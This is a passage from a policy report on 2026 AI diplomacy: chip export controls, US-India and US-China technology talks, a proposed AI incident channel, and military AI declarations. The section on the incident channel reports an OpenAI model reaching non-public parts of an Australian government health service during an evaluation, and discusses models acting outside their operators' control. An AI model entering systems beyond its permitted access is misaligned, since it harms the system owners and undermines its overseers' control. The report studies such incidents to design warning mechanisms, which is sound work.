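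On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration: seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days. The declaration is more specific than the first one. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, one of them on security and resilience. Each government would still act under its own law. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by China's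 science ministry, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain.

### India: from iCET to TRUST

India did not sign Pax Silica until February 2026, but it already had its own technology channel with Washington. Biden and Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in 2022, and their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held its first full meeting in January 2023. It covered AI, quantum computing, chips, telecoms, space and defence. The advisers led the initiative and were close enough to their leaders to push a reluctant ministry, which mattered because American export officials had treated India warily for decades.

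The defence start-up programme, INDUS-X, followed in June 2023. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its Indian counterpart, iDEX, set joint challenges in which small companies from both countries proposed solutions to the same military problem. The early challenges covered undersea communications and maritime surveillance, and a later one covered tracking objects in low orbit. The programme also introduced start-ups to investors, universities and large arms manufacturers. AI was useful for several of these problems, but INDUS-X was mainly a way to find companies and did not build a common military AI system.

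In February 2025 Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. They promised to produce a plan by the end of the year for building American-designed AI infrastructure in India, and to form an alliance of companies that make autonomous systems. They also welcomed a partnership between the American firm Anduril and India's Mahindra Group to develop maritime systems and AI-enabled defences against drones. L3Harris and Bharat Electronics were to work together on towed sonar.

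These company partnerships are the clearest defence AI work from the US-India track, but they do not go nearly as far as AUKUS. India flies a version of the same P-8 patrol aircraft on which the AUKUS partners run their submarine-detection algorithms, but neither government has publicly described sharing those algorithms with India. American officials have long worried about secrets reaching Moscow through India's Russian-made equipment. India avoids formal alliances and wants to manufacture weapons at home.

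Trade disputes disrupted the partnership while it was still new. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Trade talks stalled, and India was not among the founders of Pax Silica when it began in December. Defence cooperation held up better. The two countries' defence ministers signed a new ten-year framework in October 2025, at the height of the dispute. Apparently, officials and companies could continue work already agreed, while new projects that needed the two leaders' support had to wait.

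Trump announced a trade deal in early February 2026 that cut the tariff to 18 percent, and India joined Pax Silica later that month. Some in India saw the coalition as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though the State Department had always described it as more about AI than semiconductors. India makes few advanced chips, so it has more to gain from access to computing power than from controlling other countries' access. The order of events suggests that India's joining date depended on the tariff negotiations, whatever technology officials thought of its suitability as a partner.

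### Does denying chips to China work?

Supporters of strict controls argue that they keep the United States ahead for longer in a technology with obvious military uses, because Chinese companies with fewer and weaker chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. Controls may also give Washington something to trade in talks with Beijing. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is how hard those companies work to get around them. They would have less reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

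That evidence also shows how much gets past the controls. Calcara and Meyers note that as export controls broaden, they become harder to enforce and more profitable to evade. Others reply that governments have never enforced them seriously, and that inspectors need more money and better intelligence. The Megaspeed case partly supports this view. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, yet in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, a problem that more inspectors would not have fixed.

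Controls have also encouraged China to replace American products. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without ASML's most advanced machines. This showed that the ban on machines had not stopped Chinese chipmaking from advancing, though making phone chips does not prove that a company can supply whole data centres. In 2025 Beijing told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, including the H20. Officials in Washington who favour sales argue that China will stay dependent on American chips if it keeps buying them, but this argument is weaker if the Chinese government is trying to end that dependence.

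Both the United States and China have used export controls as leverage. When BIS extended its controls in September 2025 to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist, China restricted exports of rare earths, which hurt manufacturers in Europe and the United States. Within weeks both sides had suspended their measures for a year. Pax Silica's work on minerals is a sensible response to this dependence on China. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* praises the coalition for treating minerals, energy and chips as one problem, and describes a role for Australia at the bottom of the supply chain. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open China can threaten the same restrictions again.

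The partners' distrust may be the hardest problem to fix, because Washington keeps adding to it. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day BIS added it to the list of countries that need licences, and restored licence requirements for country groups that have long included two other signatories, Qatar and the UAE. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the new rule could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that a government spokesperson defended the country's reputation as a "trusted international business hub".

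BIS had grounds for concern about Singapore, whose authorities had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia. But Singaporean police had also helped the US by joining Commerce Department agents for checks at Megaspeed's premises in June 2025. The US will need similar help to enforce the new rule, since its agents cannot inspect a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without the local government's permission.

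## The US-China talks on AI

On 16 November 2026, Washington issued chip rules aimed mainly at China. Three days later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

By then the two governments had been talking about AI on and off for three years. They cannot share algorithms as the AUKUS partners do, because each assumes the other would use that knowledge against it. But each also worries that the other's AI will do something dangerous, leaving very little time to work out whether the act was deliberate.

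### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They announced only that officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI systems, although a Hong Kong newspaper had predicted they would promise to keep AI out of drones and nuclear command. They also agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces. China had cut several of these in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

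US and Chinese officials held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's North American department, led China's team. The Americans wanted to discuss how each side judges the risks of advanced systems, and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American export controls, which US officials had said beforehand were not up for negotiation. Both governments called the talks constructive in separate statements, but they issued no joint text.

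The United States wanted to discuss AI safety and treated its chip controls as a separate matter of national security. China saw little sense in leaving the controls out of talks on AI, because it considered them the American AI policy that did it the most harm.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made a clearer commitment at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House published this, and China's summary of the meeting included the same point, so neither government can easily deny it. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise, and American officials had spent months asking China to match it.

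The promise of human control covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not software that detects incoming missiles or advises the person deciding. A president who had a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false alarm would still be in control under the statement. Neither side defined "control" or offered a way to check it, and neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide. The UN General Assembly has since voted on the wider use of AI in nuclear command.

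Biden left office two months later. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the commitment, but it held no official AI talks with China for more than a year and a half.

### Revival through the trade talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that they had agreed to talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement in 2023. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

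This time economic officials led the talks. In July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would head the American delegation. On 20 September Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists the expiring tariff truce as the top agenda item, alongside AI and critical minerals. The officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which were in their eighth round.

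Trump was much less keen in public. Hours before he received Xi at the White House on 24 September, he said that "super intelligence", his name for AI, would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He said China felt the same way and that the US Department of Justice was enough of a guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Trump told Xi that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Xi said they should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

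By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Both governments confirmed the agreement, the Chinese side through Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

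China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House said the leaders chose the term "super intelligence" together. The difference in names could matter if anyone has to apply the agreement. A program that steers a drone is AI, but few engineers would call it super intelligence, a term they normally reserve for machines far more capable than people.

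On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. This does not strictly contradict the agreement he had just made on a warning line, which does not limit what companies may build, but it leaves the two governments little to negotiate in the dialogue.

Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the dialogue does not list this comparison.

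### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent made the military commitment public the next day in an interview with CNBC, an American business channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

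The Chinese accounts contain none of this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is not specifically about armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view. The fuller Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), omits the same points, even in the copy on the Chinese military's news site. It names four officials who attended with Xi, including He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, none of them from the armed forces.

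| Point | Who made it public | How they presented it |
|---|---|---|
| A human must be involved in major military operations | Bessent, on CNBC | Agreed by both leaders |
| AI should have "minimum guardrails" | Trump, to NBC | Agreed by both leaders, but undefined |
| AI should always stay under human control | Xinhua | Xi's view |
| The two countries should cooperate on super intelligence | Xinhua | Trump's view |
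| Action plan for the wider relationship | Xinhua | Agreed by both sides |

The two governments do not appear to have issued a joint text. Chinese summaries of such meetings often leave things out, and Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent, so he may well have described the conversation accurately. But the evidence for the military commitment is one American official's recollection, given on television. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

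Bessent's three versions would also have different effects. Suppose an admiral orders a blockade, and drones then select which ships to attack without human input. The blockade satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it probably breaks the first, which requires humans to take part in any military decision the software makes. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it could describe an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

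Trump told NBC that day that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control super intelligence and would not allow it. Wanting a human in charge of a military operation is consistent with not wanting a regulator in charge of OpenAI, but it is hard to see how he would accept international rules on AI while rejecting strong ones at home.

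*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a date for it as of 17 November, and by early December neither appeared to have reported a separate meeting of experts. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Experts may also have met without either government announcing it. If they did not meet, the dialogue missed its first deadline.

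Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left for that meeting are mostly about trade: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has publicly scheduled a decision on AI. The Shenzhen action plan could include one, though the Chinese accounts give no date for it.

### How an incident channel could work

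The incident channel is the most practical thing the talks have produced, at least on paper. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found that the public documents do not specify who will staff it, which incidents count or what either side must do after a warning. The channel cannot work in an emergency unless the two governments have settled all of these points.

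A recent case shows what the talks might be for. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its defenders would have seen an intrusion from the United States and could not easily have told that no American official had ordered it. A text published by Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

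Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. If the threshold is too low, officials will bury important messages under trivial ones. If it is too high, they will argue about whether to send anything while the other side draws its own conclusions. A threshold based on effects would be easiest to apply and would not require agreement on what superintelligence is. A government would send a warning when a model in its territory has acted outside its operator's control on computers in the other country.

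Other kinds of incident are harder. If thieves copied a powerful American model, Washington would be reluctant to tell Beijing, which it might suspect of the theft. Neither government would report an attack it had ordered. A collision between an autonomous vessel and a warship should probably be reported over a military line, because naval officers would have to deal with it.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent by agreeing to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They did not have to agree on who was at fault before giving notice.

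Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents, but they cannot monitor the channel around the clock. Each side needs a duty office with interpreters, technical staff and permission to send a first message before the leadership has approved every word. China would probably find that permission the hardest requirement to meet, because its officials rarely have such freedom in a dispute with the United States. Companies usually know first that a model has misbehaved, so a government can send a warning quickly only if the company has promptly told it.

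A first warning could be short. It would give the time, the address of the affected computers, whether the model was still running and whether anyone had authorised what it did. The sender could leave out the model's design and how it was trained. It is harder to decide whether to explain how the model got in. The ministry needs that information to secure the affected computers, but Chinese intelligence could use it to break into others with the same flaw. The sender might first tell the ministry which machine to disconnect, and give details of the flaw only after the software's maker had repaired it.

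The receiver would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government caught spying could claim that a model had escaped. A warning is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, which is a good reason to report early.

The government that receives a warning should at least acknowledge it and name someone who can answer questions. The sender should stop the model, keep the records of what it did and report again within an agreed time. Neither government is likely to promise not to retaliate, but they could agree to use the channel to ask for an explanation first, which might prevent a rushed decision.

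### Why some hotlines go unanswered

The best-known crisis line connects Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried teleprinter messages by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language, and written messages gave the other side time to translate carefully. Operators sent test messages every hour to check the line.

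Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in earnest during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

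The military lines between the United States and China have a worse record. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to answer his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times the Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. His ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

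Better equipment would not have made China answer US crisis calls, because Chinese officers usually need political approval before they can talk to the Americans in a crisis, and refusing to talk is one way Beijing shows displeasure. Some Chinese strategists also think reliable crisis lines would make the United States more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China, so they see some benefit in leaving calls unanswered.

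An incident channel for AI might work a little better, because China would also have warnings to send. Chinese companies run powerful models too, and if one escaped, Beijing would want Washington to believe its warning. The channel could also copy the Moscow line by using written messages and frequent tests. A duty officer needs no special permission to answer a routine daily message, and the other side would at least notice if the replies suddenly stopped.

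Washington and Moscow have also used an existing channel for a new technology. In 2013 they agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already exchanged notices about missiles around the clock. The Obama administration used that link in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election, but the warning did not settle the dispute.

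### Why finance officials lead the talks

It is odd that a treasury secretary announced a commitment about military operations. Scholars at Fudan University attribute the arrangement to the trade teams' contact, which after many rounds of talks is the most frequent and stable between the two governments. The teams also have authority. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate on matters both presidents care about and can get a decision faster than the diplomats and technology officials who met in Geneva.

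Finance officials can agree that a channel should exist, but they do not command forces, test models or run cyber defences, so other departments have to make it work. For the military part of the Shenzhen agreement, defence ministries would need to decide which operations count as major and what an officer must do. The September promise on military crisis communications suggests that the two governments know this.

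The arrangement also ties AI to trade. The Fudan scholars expect the dialogue to lean towards trade issues and to take a pragmatic approach to export controls and model governance. This gives China what it wanted in Geneva, which was to discuss AI with the people who deal with chips. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse too, and one side might hold back cooperation on safety to get a better deal on tariffs. An incident channel should keep working during a trade war, because each side will be most suspicious of the other then.

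### How much to expect from the talks

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. He warns that distrust could hinder even this. Brookings also held a discussion in October on practical steps for the dialogue, which the Chinese state newspaper China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). One possible template is the joint exercises run by the AI institutes, a group that does not include China. American and Chinese testers could run public tasks on models that anyone can download and compare how they judged the answers. This would show whether they agree on what counts as a dangerous result, without either side having to reveal its best system.

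Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the United States should not trade chips for promises on safety. China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise, and the United States would have trouble detecting the breach. A trade would also show Beijing that it can gain something by withholding cooperation on risks that threaten China too. Chips may also give the United States less leverage than they once did. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy. The United States will find it hard to follow Carnegie's advice, however, while the same officials negotiate over both chips and safety.

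The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank that works on crisis communications, sees much of the talks' value in regular contact. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and can tell a serious message from a routine complaint. The hourly tests of the Washington-Moscow hotline support this view, but years of regular meetings did not stop China from cutting military contacts in 2022 to punish Washington.

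Chinese officials talk about cooperation in broad terms. In September Xi described both countries as major AI powers that compete but have more reason to cooperate, and he has consistently called for human control of the technology. In Geneva his diplomats also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, which would give China more partners than it has in bilateral talks. Some Chinese commentators are suspicious of the talks with the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), they claim that Washington asked for the talks after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls further, which it did in November.

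American sceptics can cite much the same record against China. China used the Geneva meeting to complain about chips, and the two governments have disputed for years whether China has kept a 2015 pledge not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Bessent himself does not rely on the talks for protection, and told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

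The sceptics are probably right that neither government will slow its AI programme because of these talks. That objection is weaker against the incident channel, which would commit them to much less. A government can want to know whether an intrusion was an accident without trusting its rival, and the channel would take few resources to set up. The two sides could begin by naming the duty offices and sending a test message.

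## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

According to the American account that Reuters reported, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in major military operations. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to endorse a far more detailed text on military AI at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Spain. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023. At the first one, the United States presented its own principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Declaration and the REAIM process are both voluntary.

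The Pentagon had already formed a smaller group in September 2020, the AI Partnership for Defense, which brought together defence officials from 13 countries. The members were American allies and partners, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the following year. The officials compared how they applied ethical principles, handled data and trained staff. They did not try to write rules for other states, or to build systems together as the AUKUS partners now do.

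### Ten measures from Washington

The State Department presented the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and later revised it with other governments. The revised version dropped a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month, and it reached 54 by March 2024.

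Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reprint the text with a commentary. Both advised the American military, and Steene had helped to develop the Declaration. In brief, an endorsing state should:

1. have its armed forces adopt these principles
2. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI lawful
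3. have senior officials oversee systems with serious consequences
4. minimise unintended bias
5. make sure that staff take appropriate care
6. let its own defence staff audit the methods and data behind a system
7. train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily
8. define what each system is for
9. test it rigorously throughout its life
10. build in safeguards, such as a way to switch it off

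The Declaration covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll. It therefore applies to targeting software such as Maven, whose outdated data probably led to the strike on the school in Minab. An army that followed the sixth and ninth measures would record where its targeting data came from and keep checking the system after deployment.

But it would not have to show the results to anyone else. Steene and Jenks explain that the sixth measure gives no one outside a country's defence establishment a right to audit. Endorsing states also promised to publish "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, but each decides for itself what is appropriate.

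American officials took much of the text from their own rules. The fourth measure closely follows one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, which date from Trump's first term. The third resembles the senior review that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires for most autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. The United States therefore had little to change at home and mainly wanted to spread its own practices. Those practices could still be useful to a defence ministry that is buying its first AI systems and has no policy on them.

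In March 2024 the State Department held a meeting near Washington for 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups:

| Group | Led by | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States, Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards |
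| Accountability | Canada, Portugal | Training, documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, bias |

Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The full group planned to meet again in 2025 but does not appear to have done so. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it no longer convenes the other endorsers, and no other government has started doing so in its place.

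### The Hague and Seoul

The REAIM summits have outlasted the American process, partly because they don't depend on one government. A different one hosts each time, and companies, researchers and campaigners attend as well as officials.

| Summit | Who came | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 2,000 people from about 100 countries | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
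| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 governments | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 governments, 1,200 people | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The Call to Action was general. Its signatories committed to using military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Accounts differ on whether China endorsed it. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) does not include China among the endorsers of either earlier text. Harjani and Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) includes it for 2023, as did news reports at the time, and is probably right.

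REAIM's Seoul Blueprint, formally titled *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, had 20 points but committed governments to very little. On testing, for example, states promised to engage in "further discussions" about measures that might include rigorous protocols.

Just Security reports that China declined to endorse the Seoul text mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted a promise on the same subject in Lima. But the Lima statement covered only the decision itself, while the Seoul text also covered actions that inform the decision, which could include the work of early-warning software. China may also have found it easier to make such a promise directly to the United States than in a text that American allies had drafted.

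### A Coruña

Spain was due to host the third summit in September 2025, but the organisers postponed it to February 2026. By then the United States was threatening to annex Greenland, and the US administration that had helped promote the earlier texts had left office. Russia did not attend, and Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

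When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 governments present (41 percent) had endorsed the Pathways to Action. Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and an undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. If all the later signatories attended the summit, 45 would be slightly more than half of the governments present. The Pathways to Action was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

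The organisers wanted to turn the earlier principles into things a defence ministry could do. In the text that REAIM published, these include:

- writing test requirements into procurement rules
- tying each system to the uses for which it has passed its tests
- conducting legal reviews of weapons that use AI
- keeping audit trails and reporting incidents
- appointing an official responsible for the subject, such as a chief responsible AI officer
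- considering arrangements for communication in a crisis

The Pathways document is more detailed than the American declaration, but its signatories promised less. They "invite" states, companies and others to do these things "as applicable", and several points begin with "consider" or "encourage". Endorsers of the American declaration said they "will" implement its measures.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have published a full explanation for declining, but the American position was clear enough from other statements. In October 2025 the United States had voted against a UN resolution on military AI, arguing that it could lead to centralised global control over the technology and over American "warfighters". *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) also cites the administration's AI Action Plan, in which officials complained that "too many" international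 efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulation.

China's refusal is harder to explain, because the Pathways text does not mention nuclear weapons and so avoids China's main objection from Seoul. China may have seen no reason to accept even a voluntary text that the United States was rejecting.

Delegates told Waldersee that some other governments hesitated because they were unsure how US-European relations would develop. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" between restraint and the fear of falling behind an adversary. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) adds that the two powers' refusal almost certainly made others more hesitant.

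Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are surprisingly missing from the Spanish list, since a few months earlier all five had co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States opposed. They evidently had no objection to discussing the subject. Four of them border Russia, so they may have been especially reluctant to limit their own forces or to annoy Washington at a bad moment.

### Following one promise into American policy

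The Political Declaration's promise to test military AI is one of its easier commitments to trace, because defence ministries put their testing rules in writing. When the United States launched the Declaration, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised a few weeks earlier, already required realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The Declaration therefore probably did not change how American forces tested their systems. Any effect would have been on other countries, through the working group on assurance and a set of online tools that Pentagon staff were sharing with allies.

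American policy then moved the other way. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon office that independently oversees the testing of major weapons. On 9 January 2026, four weeks before the summit in Spain, he signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) to make the American military an "AI-first" force.

In the strategy, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. New commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

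He ordered seven projects to set the pace. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Project leaders report progress monthly, and officials measure how quickly they deploy the technology.

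Hegseth still wants systems tested, with operators trying them continuously in the field and reporting back within days. This can be a good way to find out whether software is useful, but it is less suited to finding rare failures before they kill someone. Thirty days is also very little time to test a new model for targeting work, especially if developers have to repeat the tests for each update.

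Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the new board could apparently waive parts of it that are not based on a statute. Whether the board has done so is not publicly known, and the Declaration includes no procedure for the other endorsers to ask whether it has.

The strategy has a passage headed "Responsible AI", but it uses the term in a different sense than before. In that passage, Hegseth bans models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Only one of the Declaration's ten measures is about lawfulness. Most of the others cover matters the law largely leaves open, such as how much testing is enough and how well an operator must understand the machine.

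The dispute with Anthropic showed the possible consequences of the new contract terms. In February 2026 the company refused to remove limits on the use of its models for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance, and the government banned its products and designated it a supply-chain risk. American forces nevertheless continued to use its Claude model in strikes on Iran, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026).

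On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that sped up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies and revoked some of Biden's restrictions. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which is consistent with the Declaration's principle of accountability within the chain of command. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even sees the June directives as a turn toward caution, after an initial period in which the administration placed fairly few limits on AI companies.

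Britain offers a more encouraging comparison. In November 2024, two months after endorsing the Seoul text, its defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI that covers testing and legal compliance and makes named senior officers responsible for them. The summit may deserve less credit than this timing suggests, because the directive carried out ethical principles that Britain had adopted in 2022, before the first REAIM meeting. Even with the directive in place, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) was still calling for limits in October 2026 as a new government expanded its plans.

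### What voluntary norms can change

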